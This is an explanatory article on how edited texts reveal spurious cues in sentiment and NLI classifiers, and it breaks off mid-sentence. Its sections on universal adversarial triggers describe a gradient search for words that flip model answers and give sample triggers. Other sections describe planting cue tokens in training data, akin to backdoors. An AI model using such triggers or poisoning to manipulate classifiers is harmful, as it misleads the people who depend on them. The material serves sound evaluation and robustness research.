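# Testing text classifiers for spurious word cues with inserted words, deleted words and human-revised examples

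## Spurious cues in text and how edited pairs reveal them

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Developers usually train a model on thousands of labeled texts and then measure its accuracy, the share of new texts it labels correctly. High accuracy can be misleading because training data often contain spurious cues, which are words or surface patterns that predict the label in a dataset but do not make it correct. This is a working definition, and researchers dispute which words fit it. A classifier that relies on spurious cues works only as long as they still predict the label. To test whether a classifier relies on a cue, researchers edit a text slightly and compare the classifier's labels for the two versions.

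Most of this research concerns two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the classifier decides whether a text is positive or negative, and it should label "A tedious film with a dull script" as negative. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", the correct answer is entailment. In both tasks, an answer is correct if it matches the gold label, the label that human annotators accept as right for that text.

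### How cues get into a dataset

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for three new captions for each one: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The old caption became the premise and the new one the hypothesis, and they labelled each pair according to which kind of caption they had asked for. The corpus has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, including the whole test set, four more workers independently chose a label, and a label chosen by at least three of the five workers became the gold label.

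Workers who have to write three sentences per caption soon settle on formulas. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several of these from word counts. For a true caption, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a caption that might be true, they added a purpose or cause that the photograph could not confirm. For a false caption, they often used a negation or described someone sleeping, since a sleeping person cannot be doing what the premise describes. "Cat" is probably frequent in false captions because many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may also have encouraged these patterns, since the sample caption had two dogs running through a field and the sample answers included "animals outdoors", a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") and pets on a couch.

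Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. To test how well these patterns predict the label, they trained a hypothesis-only model, an NLI classifier that is given only the hypothesis and so cannot compare it with the premise, as the task requires. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The model labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. MultiNLI, a later dataset described briefly in *Lost in Inference* (2024), was collected in a similar way but has premises from nine sources of written and spoken English. On its two test sets, the model scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

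Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most common label on six of the ten. They also looked for single words that give the answer away, using the share of a word's occurrences that go with a label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

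Here $w$ is a word in the hypothesis and $l$ is a label. An uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each of the three SNLI labels. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, "cat" 0.84 and "Nobody" 1.00.

Counts over the whole SNLI training set are similar. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found "is sleeping" 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, and "nobody is" 1,784 times, all of them in contradictions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made the stronger claim that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in an entailment pair. The counts support a slightly weaker claim, since 14% of the "is sleeping" pairs are entailment or neutral. No single word explains the 67%, though. "Sleeping" occurs in only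 3.2% of contradictions, so a hypothesis-only model must be combining many small clues. Sentence length is one such clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral.

Newer models learn the same cues from SNLI, which has not changed. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained language model, on SNLI and got 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the cues either, at least without further filtering. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. A hypothesis-only version of BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, scored between 86% and 96% on the hypotheses that these models wrote, against 72% on the human ones. The language models also repeated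 phrases more than people do. For example, "swimming in a pool" occurs over 10,000 times in the training portion of the GPT-4 dataset, which has about 134,000 pairs.

Spurious cues can also occur in text that was not written for the dataset. Film reviewers mention a film's genre, and if one genre gets worse reviews than another, its name predicts the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that classifiers trained on reviews from the film site IMDb were sensitive to mentions of genre for this reason. In news, the cue may be the publisher's name. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the word "Reuters" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones in a popular fake news dataset whose real articles all came from that news agency.

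### Why an ordinary test set hides the problem

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside part of the same data they use for training. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a spurious cue as "equally present in both splits". If 86% of the training pairs with "is sleeping" are contradictions, then roughly 86% of such test pairs are too, and a model that has learned nothing about these pairs except "sleeping means contradiction" will be right on roughly 86% of them. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption within one part of SNLI, but the people who wrote the pairs followed the same instructions, and developed the same habits from them, in every part.

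One way to check a classifier without editing any text is to test it on a different dataset. Verma did this with three classifiers, after removing the agency's name and other giveaways. The strongest, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), had an F1 score of 0.9993 out of 1 on the original dataset. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, all three ranked true and false items little better than chance. This is good evidence that the original score did not measure the detection of falsehood, but it does not identify a specific cue, because topic, length and style all changed at once. The agency's name was only one of the cues. When Verma removed it from the data, along with the topic field and duplicate articles, the score of a simple linear classifier trained on the rest dropped only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the two groups of publishers also write differently.

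Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had misclassified. DIIN, the best of three strong models of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. *HypoNLI* (2020) reported that the pretrained models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were also vulnerable on pairs where the cue suggests the wrong label. The gap between easy and hard pairs suggests that models rely on the cue, but the hard pairs may be hard for other reasons.

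A model may not use a cue even when that cue strongly predicts a label in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) collected ten patterns that predict a label in MultiNLI, removed each pattern from a sample of pairs while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's probability for that label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model showed reliance on it.

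### Changing the cue or the label

An edit can change the suspected cue or leave it alone, and it can change the gold label or leave it alone. That gives four kinds of edit. To see what each can reveal, suppose that in some training set the horror films got mostly bad reviews and the romantic films mostly good ones, and take this review, whose gold label is negative:

"A tedious horror film with a dull script."

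Two imaginary classifiers both label the original review correctly. The sound model bases its label on the reviewer's opinion of the film. The cue-following model uses only the genre, labeling horror "negative" and romance "positive".

| | Gold label kept (negative) | Gold label changed (to positive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue kept ("horror")** | "A tedious horror film with a boring script."<br>Sound model: negative<br>Cue-following model: negative | "A gripping horror film with a clever script."<br>Sound model: positive<br>Cue-following model: **negative** |
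| **Cue changed (to "romantic")** | "A tedious romantic film with a dull script."<br>Sound model: negative<br>Cue-following model: **positive** | "A gripping romantic film with a clever script."<br>Sound model: positive<br>Cue-following model: positive |

The sound model and the cue-following model disagree in two of the cells. The lower left cell shows a label-preserving edit, which changes the suspected cue but not the gold label, so a sound model should keep its answer. The upper right cell shows a label-changing edit, which changes the gold label but not the suspected cue. A sound model should change its answer here, but a cue-following model does not, which reveals its reliance on the cue.

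Changing both the cue and the gold label doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the cue. If someone turned the review into praise for a romantic film, the cue-following model would change its answer from negative to positive, just as a model that understands reviews would. In the original review, the cue and the gold label point to the same answer. Changing one makes them point to different answers, and because there are only two labels, changing the other makes them match again. An edited text can distinguish the two models only if they would give different answers to it.

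The upper left cell cannot expose a cue-following model either, but it is useful as a control. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) uses roughly this kind of edit, such as replacing the word "man" with an emoji, which changes the sentence's surface but not its meaning. A classifier that changes its answer after harmless rewording might also change it after a genre swap for reasons unrelated to genre.

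Both informative edits are worth running because each can miss something the other helps to reveal. A broken classifier that answers "negative" to everything would pass every label-preserving edit of a negative review, but a label-changing edit would catch it. A classifier that still answers "negative" to the gripping horror film may be following the word "horror", or it may not have learned that "gripping" is praise. The label-preserving edit helps to separate these explanations because it changes only the genre. Unlike the two classifiers in the table, most real ones combine a cue with the rest of the text, so swapping the cue may shift the probability of a label without changing the answer. Researchers therefore run many edited texts and count the answers, or measure the shift in probability directly, as Ravuru and Srivastava do.

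The same scheme works for NLI, where an editor can more easily keep the cue fixed by changing only the other sentence. One SNLI pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", a contradiction. If an editor changes the premise to "A man naps on a bench" and leaves the hypothesis alone, the gold label becomes entailment. A hypothesis-only model receives the same input as before, so its prediction cannot change. For a label-preserving edit, the editor would replace "sleeping" with another activity that the premise rules out. "Swimming in a lake" would preserve the contradiction, but 83% of the SNLI training hypotheses with "swimming in" are also contradictions, so the edit would replace one cue with another.

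### Who makes the edits

Edits come from four sources. The cheapest is a short program that applies one rule to every text, such as replacing "horror" with "romantic". Crowd workers can make freer changes. Kaushik and colleagues paid them to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs until a different label applied, changing no more than necessary. Experts can target the skills that a dataset is supposed to test. Gardner and colleagues did this by writing contrast sets, which are small groups of variants of existing test examples. The newest source is language models. Román Jaimes used GPT-5 mini to rewrite SNLI premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, and Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to remove cues while keeping the label.

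Rules are best suited to label-preserving edits, because a program can find and replace a word without understanding the text. Changing the gold label by rule is much harder because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, it usually requires a model that can already do the task. Language models partly solve this problem, but somebody still has to check their edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits that had passed their automatic checks, they found that 94 preserved the gold label.

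## Inserting cue words

One label-preserving edit is to insert the suspected cue into a text. Some researchers insert the cue only into test texts, to find out whether a trained classifier learned it from ordinary training data. Others plant a cue of their own in the training data, so that they know in advance which cue to look for, and then check whether the classifier uses it.

### Adding a phrase to NLI hypotheses

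Before designing the tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read a sample of pairs that a leading MultiNLI model had misclassified. They judged that words such as "no" and "not" had caused about 13% of the errors by leading the model to answer "contradiction". To test this on a larger scale, they appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set, a set of labeled pairs that the models had not trained on. For example, one hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true".

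The edit preserves the gold label because the added clause is true whatever the premise describes. If $h$ is the hypothesis and $T$ is a statement that is always true, then "$h$ and $T$" is true in exactly the same situations as $h$:

$$h \land T \equiv h$$

A premise that entails $h$ therefore also entails the longer hypothesis, and the same goes for contradiction and neutral.

In another test, Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true". They meant this phrase to lower the share of words that the two sentences have in common, but it also works as a control for the negation phrase, since it also adds no information and doesn't contain "not". *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) repeated both tests on three pretrained models. The table gives accuracy in percent on the pairs whose genres match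 the training data.

| Model | Unedited | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six older models (Naik and colleagues) | 70.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| BERT (Aspillaga and colleagues) | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| XLNet (Aspillaga and colleagues) | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa (Aspillaga and colleagues) | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 |

Inserting the negation phrase lowered the pretrained models' scores by about 30 points each, but most of that drop is not evidence of reliance on "not". The control phrase, which contains no negation, accounts for about three quarters of the drop in the older models and between 62% and 86% of it in the pretrained ones.

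The errors also differ from those expected of a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. Such a model should start calling entailment and neutral pairs contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in these errors. Instead, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. Most of the errors by BERT and XLNet were also wrong "neutral" answers, given for entailment pairs, while RoBERTa mostly called neutral pairs entailment.

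Naik and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to word overlap. They argue that the models had learned that a hypothesis is probably entailed if it shares most of its words with the premise, and that the extra words reduced the overlap. Overlap can't be the whole explanation for XLNet. When Aspillaga and colleagues appended "and true is true" several times, XLNet's accuracy rose again as the number of repetitions increased and almost returned to its level on unedited pairs, even though the overlap had fallen further.

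Training on the inserted phrase is a limited remedy. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, after adding a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to the 70.2% it scored on unedited pairs. It scored only 49.0% when they appended "green is not red" to the test pairs instead, which shows that it had learned to ignore just the phrase it was trained on.

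### Single words that change the answer

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found much stronger effects with a single word. They wrote a program to search for the word, rather than starting from a suspected cue. The program searches for the word that most often produces a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of any SNLI hypothesis.

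The search begins by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch. An NLI model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program calculates how small changes to those numbers would affect the model's answer. From this it estimates which word in the vocabulary would work best as a replacement:

$$\underset{e' \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\min}\; (e' - e)^\top \nabla_{e} L$$

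Here $e$ is the embedding of the current word, $e'$ is the embedding of a candidate, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all embeddings. $L$ is the model's loss for the wrong answer, averaged over the batch, and it is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. Because the formula gives only an estimate, the program tests the 40 candidates with the best estimates on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the step.

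Wallace and colleagues ran the search on two NLI models from 2016 and 2017. For one of them, called Decomposable Attention, they report how often it gave each answer to test pairs whose gold label was entailment:

| Word in front of the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| nobody | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| never | 1.1% | 3.0% | 95.9% |
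| sad | 0.5% | 94.2% | 5.3% |
| championship | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

The words also lowered the accuracy of a third model that the search had not used. "Nobody" reduced its accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%. The best words for contradiction pairs lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap explains this too, since a fixed word cannot make a hypothesis more similar to its premise.

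To see whether these words were cues in the dataset, they ranked all SNLI words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

"Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "cats" were close behind. A few successful words ranked low, such as "adoptive", which pushed answers toward neutral but was only at the 27th percentile for that label. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and took words directly from the top of the contradiction ranking. Inserting "TV" reduced Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.5%, and "naked" reduced it to 3.8%. This is better evidence of a learned cue than the search results, because word counts alone determined the choice of words.

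### Reversing the answer and keeping the cue

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used an edit that changes the label. In its task, which is related to NLI, the model reads a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. It has to choose the warrant under which the reason supports the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

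The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, only three points below people without training in the task. But BERT also scored up to 71% when given only the two warrants, which are not enough to determine the answer without the claim. Niven and Kao therefore looked for words that predict the correct warrant. For each word, they counted the examples in which it occurs in just one of the two warrants and calculated how often that warrant is correct. The strongest single-word cue they found was "not". It occurs in just one warrant in 64% of all examples, and that warrant is correct in 61% of those.

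They then added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer reversed. The Google claim became "Google is a harmful monopoly", which makes the other warrant correct. Negating the claim removes a "not" in this example and inserts one in others, but the wording of the warrants never changes. A model that looks only at the warrants must therefore choose the same one for the original and the copy. It gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores 50% whatever cues the warrants contain.

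BERT, trained on the original examples, averaged 50% on this test and scored 53% in its best run. Niven and Kao conclude that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The conclusion seems fair for this 2018 model, trained on only 1,210 examples, because the warrant-only result and the result on the reversed copies both support it. The evidence about "not" in particular is weaker, because choosing the warrant with "not" is right only 52% of the time in the original test set. BERT must have relied mostly on other clues to reach 77%.

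### Controls for an inserted word

The effect of "and true is true" shows why a cue needs a neutral counterpart. Researchers should also insert a word or phrase of similar length and kind that does not predict any label, and attribute only the difference between the two effects to the cue. For BERT, the negation phrase causes a total drop of 28.7 points, 3.9 more than the neutral phrase. The comparison is still imperfect because "and false is not true" also adds the word "false", so "and false is false" would be a useful further control.

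The direction of the errors can partly replace a control test with a neutral word. Wallace and colleagues did not report such a test, but "nobody" and "championship" moved the same hypotheses toward different labels. This would be hard to explain if any stray word simply confused the model. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) more directly compares words selected by a search with random words.

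Random words are a neutral control only if nobody selects them for their effect on the classifier. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a baseline for film reviews called "random triggers", made by sampling words at random but keeping those that most disrupted the classifier. The resulting trigger, "pointless sooooo lifeless", reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11%. This is a reasonable baseline for an attack, but it would be useless as a neutral control.

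The neutral word also has to go in the same place as the cue. XLNet's accuracy fell by 18 points when Aspillaga and colleagues appended "and true is true" once to the hypothesis, but by only 2 points when they appended it five times to the premise. If they had put the negation in the hypothesis and the control phrase in the premise, they would have attributed nearly all of the negation's drop in accuracy to "not".

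Finally, testers need to check that the gold label still holds after the insertion. Naik and colleagues asked three people to label edited pairs. Their answers matched the original label for 91% of the pairs with "and true is true" in the hypothesis, and for 85% of those with the repeated phrase in the premise. Naik and colleagues considered these rates similar to the usual agreement on MultiNLI, but did not give a separate figure for the negation phrase.

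This check is more important when a search chooses the words, because the easiest way to change a classifier's answer is to change the meaning of the text. To prevent this in their tests on film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from the search. It found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj and colleagues wanted more natural phrases and did not exclude sentiment words, and one of their phrases was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A classifier that answers "negative" when this phrase is placed before a positive review may be responding reasonably to what the text says.

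"Nobody" raises a similar doubt in SNLI. One edited hypothesis in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor". It isn't grammatical, but a reader may take it to mean that nobody is buying anything, which would make "contradiction" a defensible answer. "TV" and "championship" make the sentence just as odd but don't negate it, so their effects are more convincing.

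### Planting a cue in the training data

With a natural cue, researchers can only infer what a model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted models for which they knew the answer. They were evaluating salience methods, which score how much each word contributed to a prediction, and such scores are hard to judge without knowing which words the model really used. Their procedure has four steps:

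1. Choose a rule that links certain words to a label.
2. Copy some texts from the original dataset, insert those words at random positions, and give each copy the label that the rule prescribes, whatever the text means.
3. Train one classifier on the original data and another on the original data plus the copies, which make the dataset 20% larger.
4. Test both classifiers on new texts that all contain the cue and have labels that follow the rule.

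They used invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which never occur in the original texts, so no earlier example could contradict the rule. They planted three kinds of cue:

| Cue | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | The text contains #0 | The text contains #1 |
| Token in context | The text contains #0 and the token "contoken" | The text contains #1 and the token "contoken" |
| Ordered pair | #0 comes before #1 | #1 comes before #0 |

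The last two imitate multi-word cues. In film reviews, for example, classifiers can rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", but "3" alone is weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion. To stop a model from learning a simpler rule, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens on its own into some of the original texts without changing their labels.

They planted each cue in two film review datasets and in a set of Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. On the nine resulting test sets, BERT classifiers trained with the cue averaged 99.9% accuracy, with a low of 99.7%. Classifiers trained without the cue scored 50% on the same texts. Both results are necessary because the high accuracy shows that the classifier learned the rule, while the 50% accuracy shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the prescribed labels.

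Bastings and colleagues chose the prescribed label at random, so it agreed with the meaning of the review about half the time. A classifier that read every review perfectly would therefore score about 50%, and the second classifier's 50% does not show that it was guessing. A classifier that scored 100% must have followed the cue against the meaning of the text in about half of the cases. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this, because planting the cue lowered accuracy on unedited texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

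With BERT, a simple salience method based on the size of the gradient ranked the planted tokens at the top almost every time. A popular alternative, which multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, ranked them at the top only 29% to 59% of the time. With an older recurrent network, that alternative found all the single-token cues, but it found the token-in-context cue in long film reviews only 35% of the time. A method that finds simple cues may therefore miss slightly more complicated ones.

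### Reversing a planted cue at test time

Few natural cues predict a label perfectly. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted a weaker one, using an ordinary word. They took reviews from the site Yelp, which carry ratings from 1 to 5, and deleted every "honestly". They then put the word back at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, more often in reviews with higher ratings. For the reversed test set, they turned these rates around:

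| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and normal test: share with "honestly" | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Reversed test: share with "honestly" | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Suppose all ratings are equally common and a classifier uses only the word "honestly". Its best strategy is to predict 5 when the word is present and 1 otherwise. On the normal test, this is right for every review rated 1 or 5 and wrong for the rest, so its accuracy is 40%. On the reversed test, it is always wrong. A classifier that ignores the word should score the same on both tests. BERT scored 63.4% on the normal test and 36.4% on the reversed one, so it must have used both the word and the rest of the review.

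The reversed test has a built-in neutral control. If the ratings are equally common, "honestly" occurs equally often in the normal and reversed test sets, always at the start of a sentence, so any general disturbance from the word should affect both scores alike. But the difference between the scores combines two effects, since the cue can raise the normal score as well as lower the reversed one. Separating them requires a third test on unmodified reviews, which Zhou and colleagues also ran.

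Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with four emotion labels from Go Emotions, a dataset of short texts, and BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. Weakening the cue in training usually made the drop smaller. In the Yelp experiment, they also measured how much "honestly" contributed to BERT's choice of the highest rating. That contribution fell by about two thirds when they multiplied all insertion rates by 0.8.

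Larger models were generally less sensitive to the word, but it still affected them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on the data with the planted cue and compared them with BERT by macro F1, a score out of 1 that gives each label equal weight. When the rates were reversed, BERT lost 0.31 on Yelp and 0.48 on Go Emotions. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters lost 0.04 and 0.32, and Llama 3 with 8 billion lost 0.10 and 0.23. Llama 2 with 13 billion lost 0.56 on Yelp, more than BERT, but this drop was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that larger models are more sensitive to the word.

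Three training methods meant to resist spurious cues did not eliminate the effect either. One of them, AFR, gives more weight to examples that an earlier version of the model handled badly. AFR lost 0.31 on Yelp, the same as ordinary BERT.

### Cues in prompts

A large language model can label a new text using a few labeled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. It can also pick up a cue from those examples, so a researcher can plant the cue there instead of in a training set. Zhou and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which Tang and others embedded several cue patterns in prompt examples to see whether language models would follow them.

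The reversed test can also be applied to examples in a prompt. Suppose that every positive example contains "honestly" and no negative one does. The researcher asks the model to classify a negative review containing "honestly", then repeats the question with a prompt in which the word appears equally often in positive and negative examples. Because the review is the same both times, a difference between the answers cannot be explained by the word itself changing how the model reads the review.

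But following the cue is less clearly a mistake for a prompted model than for a trained classifier. If the prompt consists only of examples in which the word and the sentiment always agree, the task could equally well be judging the sentiment or spotting the word. A clear instruction to judge the reviewer's opinion removes the ambiguity, so a fair test should include one.

Results from fine-tuned models are not enough to predict how a model will respond to a prompt. The Llama models were fine-tuned on a whole training set containing the planted word, while a prompt may contain only a handful of examples. These models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the size of their losses is a poor guide to current systems, which are much stronger.

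### What planted cues leave open about natural ones

A planted cue shows that a model can learn a certain kind of rule from a certain amount of evidence. It does not show that the model has learned a particular natural cue, for which the evidence is usually much weaker. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues inserted occurred in at least a sixth of the training texts and, in the single-token version, always indicated the correct label. "Sleeping" in SNLI is rarer and less reliable, so a model that learns the inserted token "#0" perfectly might still give "sleeping" little weight.

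A model may also rely on one natural cue more than another that predicts the label just as well. For example, BERT and RoBERTa relied on different MultiNLI patterns in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests.

The biggest difference is that natural cues are usually relevant to the task. "#0" means nothing, so any influence it has on a sentiment label is an error. But "not" often turns an entailment into a contradiction, and a good NLI model has to use it. The test therefore has to show that "not" affects the model's prediction in sentences where it makes no difference to the correct answer, as Naik and colleagues tried to do with "and false is not true".

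Zhou and colleagues object that planted words are often too obvious to be realistic, so they also planted subtler cues. In one version, they replaced "honestly" with any of 15 similar expressions, such as "frankly speaking". When they reversed the rates, BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell from 63.5% to 44.8%, a large drop, though smaller than with the single word. In another version, they had a language model rewrite reviews in a formal or casual style and linked the style to the rating. This is closer to how real reviews differ, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the correct rating of some middling reviews, a risk that inserting "honestly" largely avoids.

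## Deleting and replacing cue words

Inserting a word can show that it changes a model's answer, but not how much the model depends on that word in ordinary texts. To find out, researchers take the word out of texts that already contain it and compare the predictions before and after. Suppose again that the horror films in a training set got mostly bad reviews, which makes "horror" a spurious cue for "negative", and take this review:

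"This tedious horror has a dull script."

There are four common ways to remove the cue:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "This tedious has a dull script." |
| Masking | "This tedious ▢ has a dull script." |
| Neutral word | "This tedious film has a dull script." |
| Rewritten phrase | "I found it tedious, and the script is dull." |

The box stands for a placeholder, which may be a special token or a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding. A program can delete or mask any word. A neutral replacement must fit the sentence without predicting a label. "Film" fits here, and word counts can show whether it is more common under one label. Rewriting requires a person or a language model, but it is often the only option when the cue is a pattern such as sentence length.

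### Why plain deletion is ambiguous

Suppose that deleting "horror" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.80. The classifier may have relied on the word, but it may also be responding to the resulting phrase, "This tedious has", which is unlike anything in its training data.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example in which the second explanation is much more likely. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the comma after "clearly" with a padding token, which normally fills up short texts, the probability fell to 0.890. The comma has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion, so the classifier was probably responding to the damage to the sentence.

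In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that the edit certainly caused the change in the model's output, since nothing else changed. But they worry that the model never learned how to treat text with missing or replaced words, so its output depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a tester masks the word, every input becomes the same placeholder. No training example determined the model's output for that placeholder, so the test doesn't measure what the model learned from the data, as a test for cues should.

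One partial check is to give the classifier a completely blank or masked text. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) requires a classifier to assign roughly equal probabilities to all labels in both cases, and one of its models, NT50m, did not meet this condition.

Removing a single word usually does little damage. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one word at a time from the inputs of BERT classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on sentences from film reviews, by 4.9 points on SNLI and by 1.1 points on much longer reading comprehension texts. Deleting about half of the words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Some of each drop comes from lost information, so the broken wording probably accounts for less than the full drop. But accuracy reflects only changed answers, and the comma example shows that a probability can move by nine points without changing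 the answer.

### Confident answers to fragments

Broken text can also fail to change a prediction when it should. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), the researchers kept deleting words for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, a procedure they call input reduction. At each step they estimated the importance of every remaining word:

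$$\text{importance of } x_i = p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - p(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})$$

Here $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer $y$ for the text $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ is the text without the word $x_i$. They then deleted one of the least important words and repeated the step. They followed several deletion paths at once to find the shortest possible remaining text.

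For SNLI, words were deleted only from the hypothesis. One example paired the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" with the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street". The model, a recurrent network from 2017, correctly answered "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis was cut to "dancing", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.706, although the premise describes people dancing. On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis were enough to keep the model's answer.

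Feng and colleagues then asked crowd workers to label the remnants. The remnants all came from pairs the model had classified correctly, so its own accuracy on them was 100%.

| Gold label | Human accuracy, full hypothesis | Human accuracy, remnant |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The workers also saw little difference between these remnants and equally short ones made by deleting words at random. Feng and colleagues conclude that the remnants are nonsense and that the model is overconfident because nobody trained it to be unsure about such inputs. Calling the remnants nonsense is a little too strong for contradictions, where people still did much better than the 33% expected from guessing. People could see the full premise, so even a single remaining word could be informative. For example, "sleeping" can contradict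 a premise about people dancing.

Spurious cues may also be part of the explanation. When Feng and colleagues ran a second model, Decomposable Attention, on 150 of the remnants, it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. Cues that both models learned from SNLI would make them agree on the answer, but overconfidence alone would not.

Pretrained models behave similarly. Hase and colleagues searched for small sets of words that would preserve the answers of a BERT model trained on SNLI. The model's average confidence in its original answers was 1.7 points higher with only 5% to 50% of the words visible than with the full text.

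An unchanged prediction after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the text sensibly. If someone deleted "tedious" and "dull" from the example, a classifier might still predict "negative" for "This horror has a script". It might be relying on "horror", or its prediction might stay the same even when the evidence is removed.

### Averaging over plausible replacements

Kim and colleagues avoid broken text by trying many replacements for the word. They mask it, have BERT estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap, and average the classifier's predictions using these likelihoods as weights:

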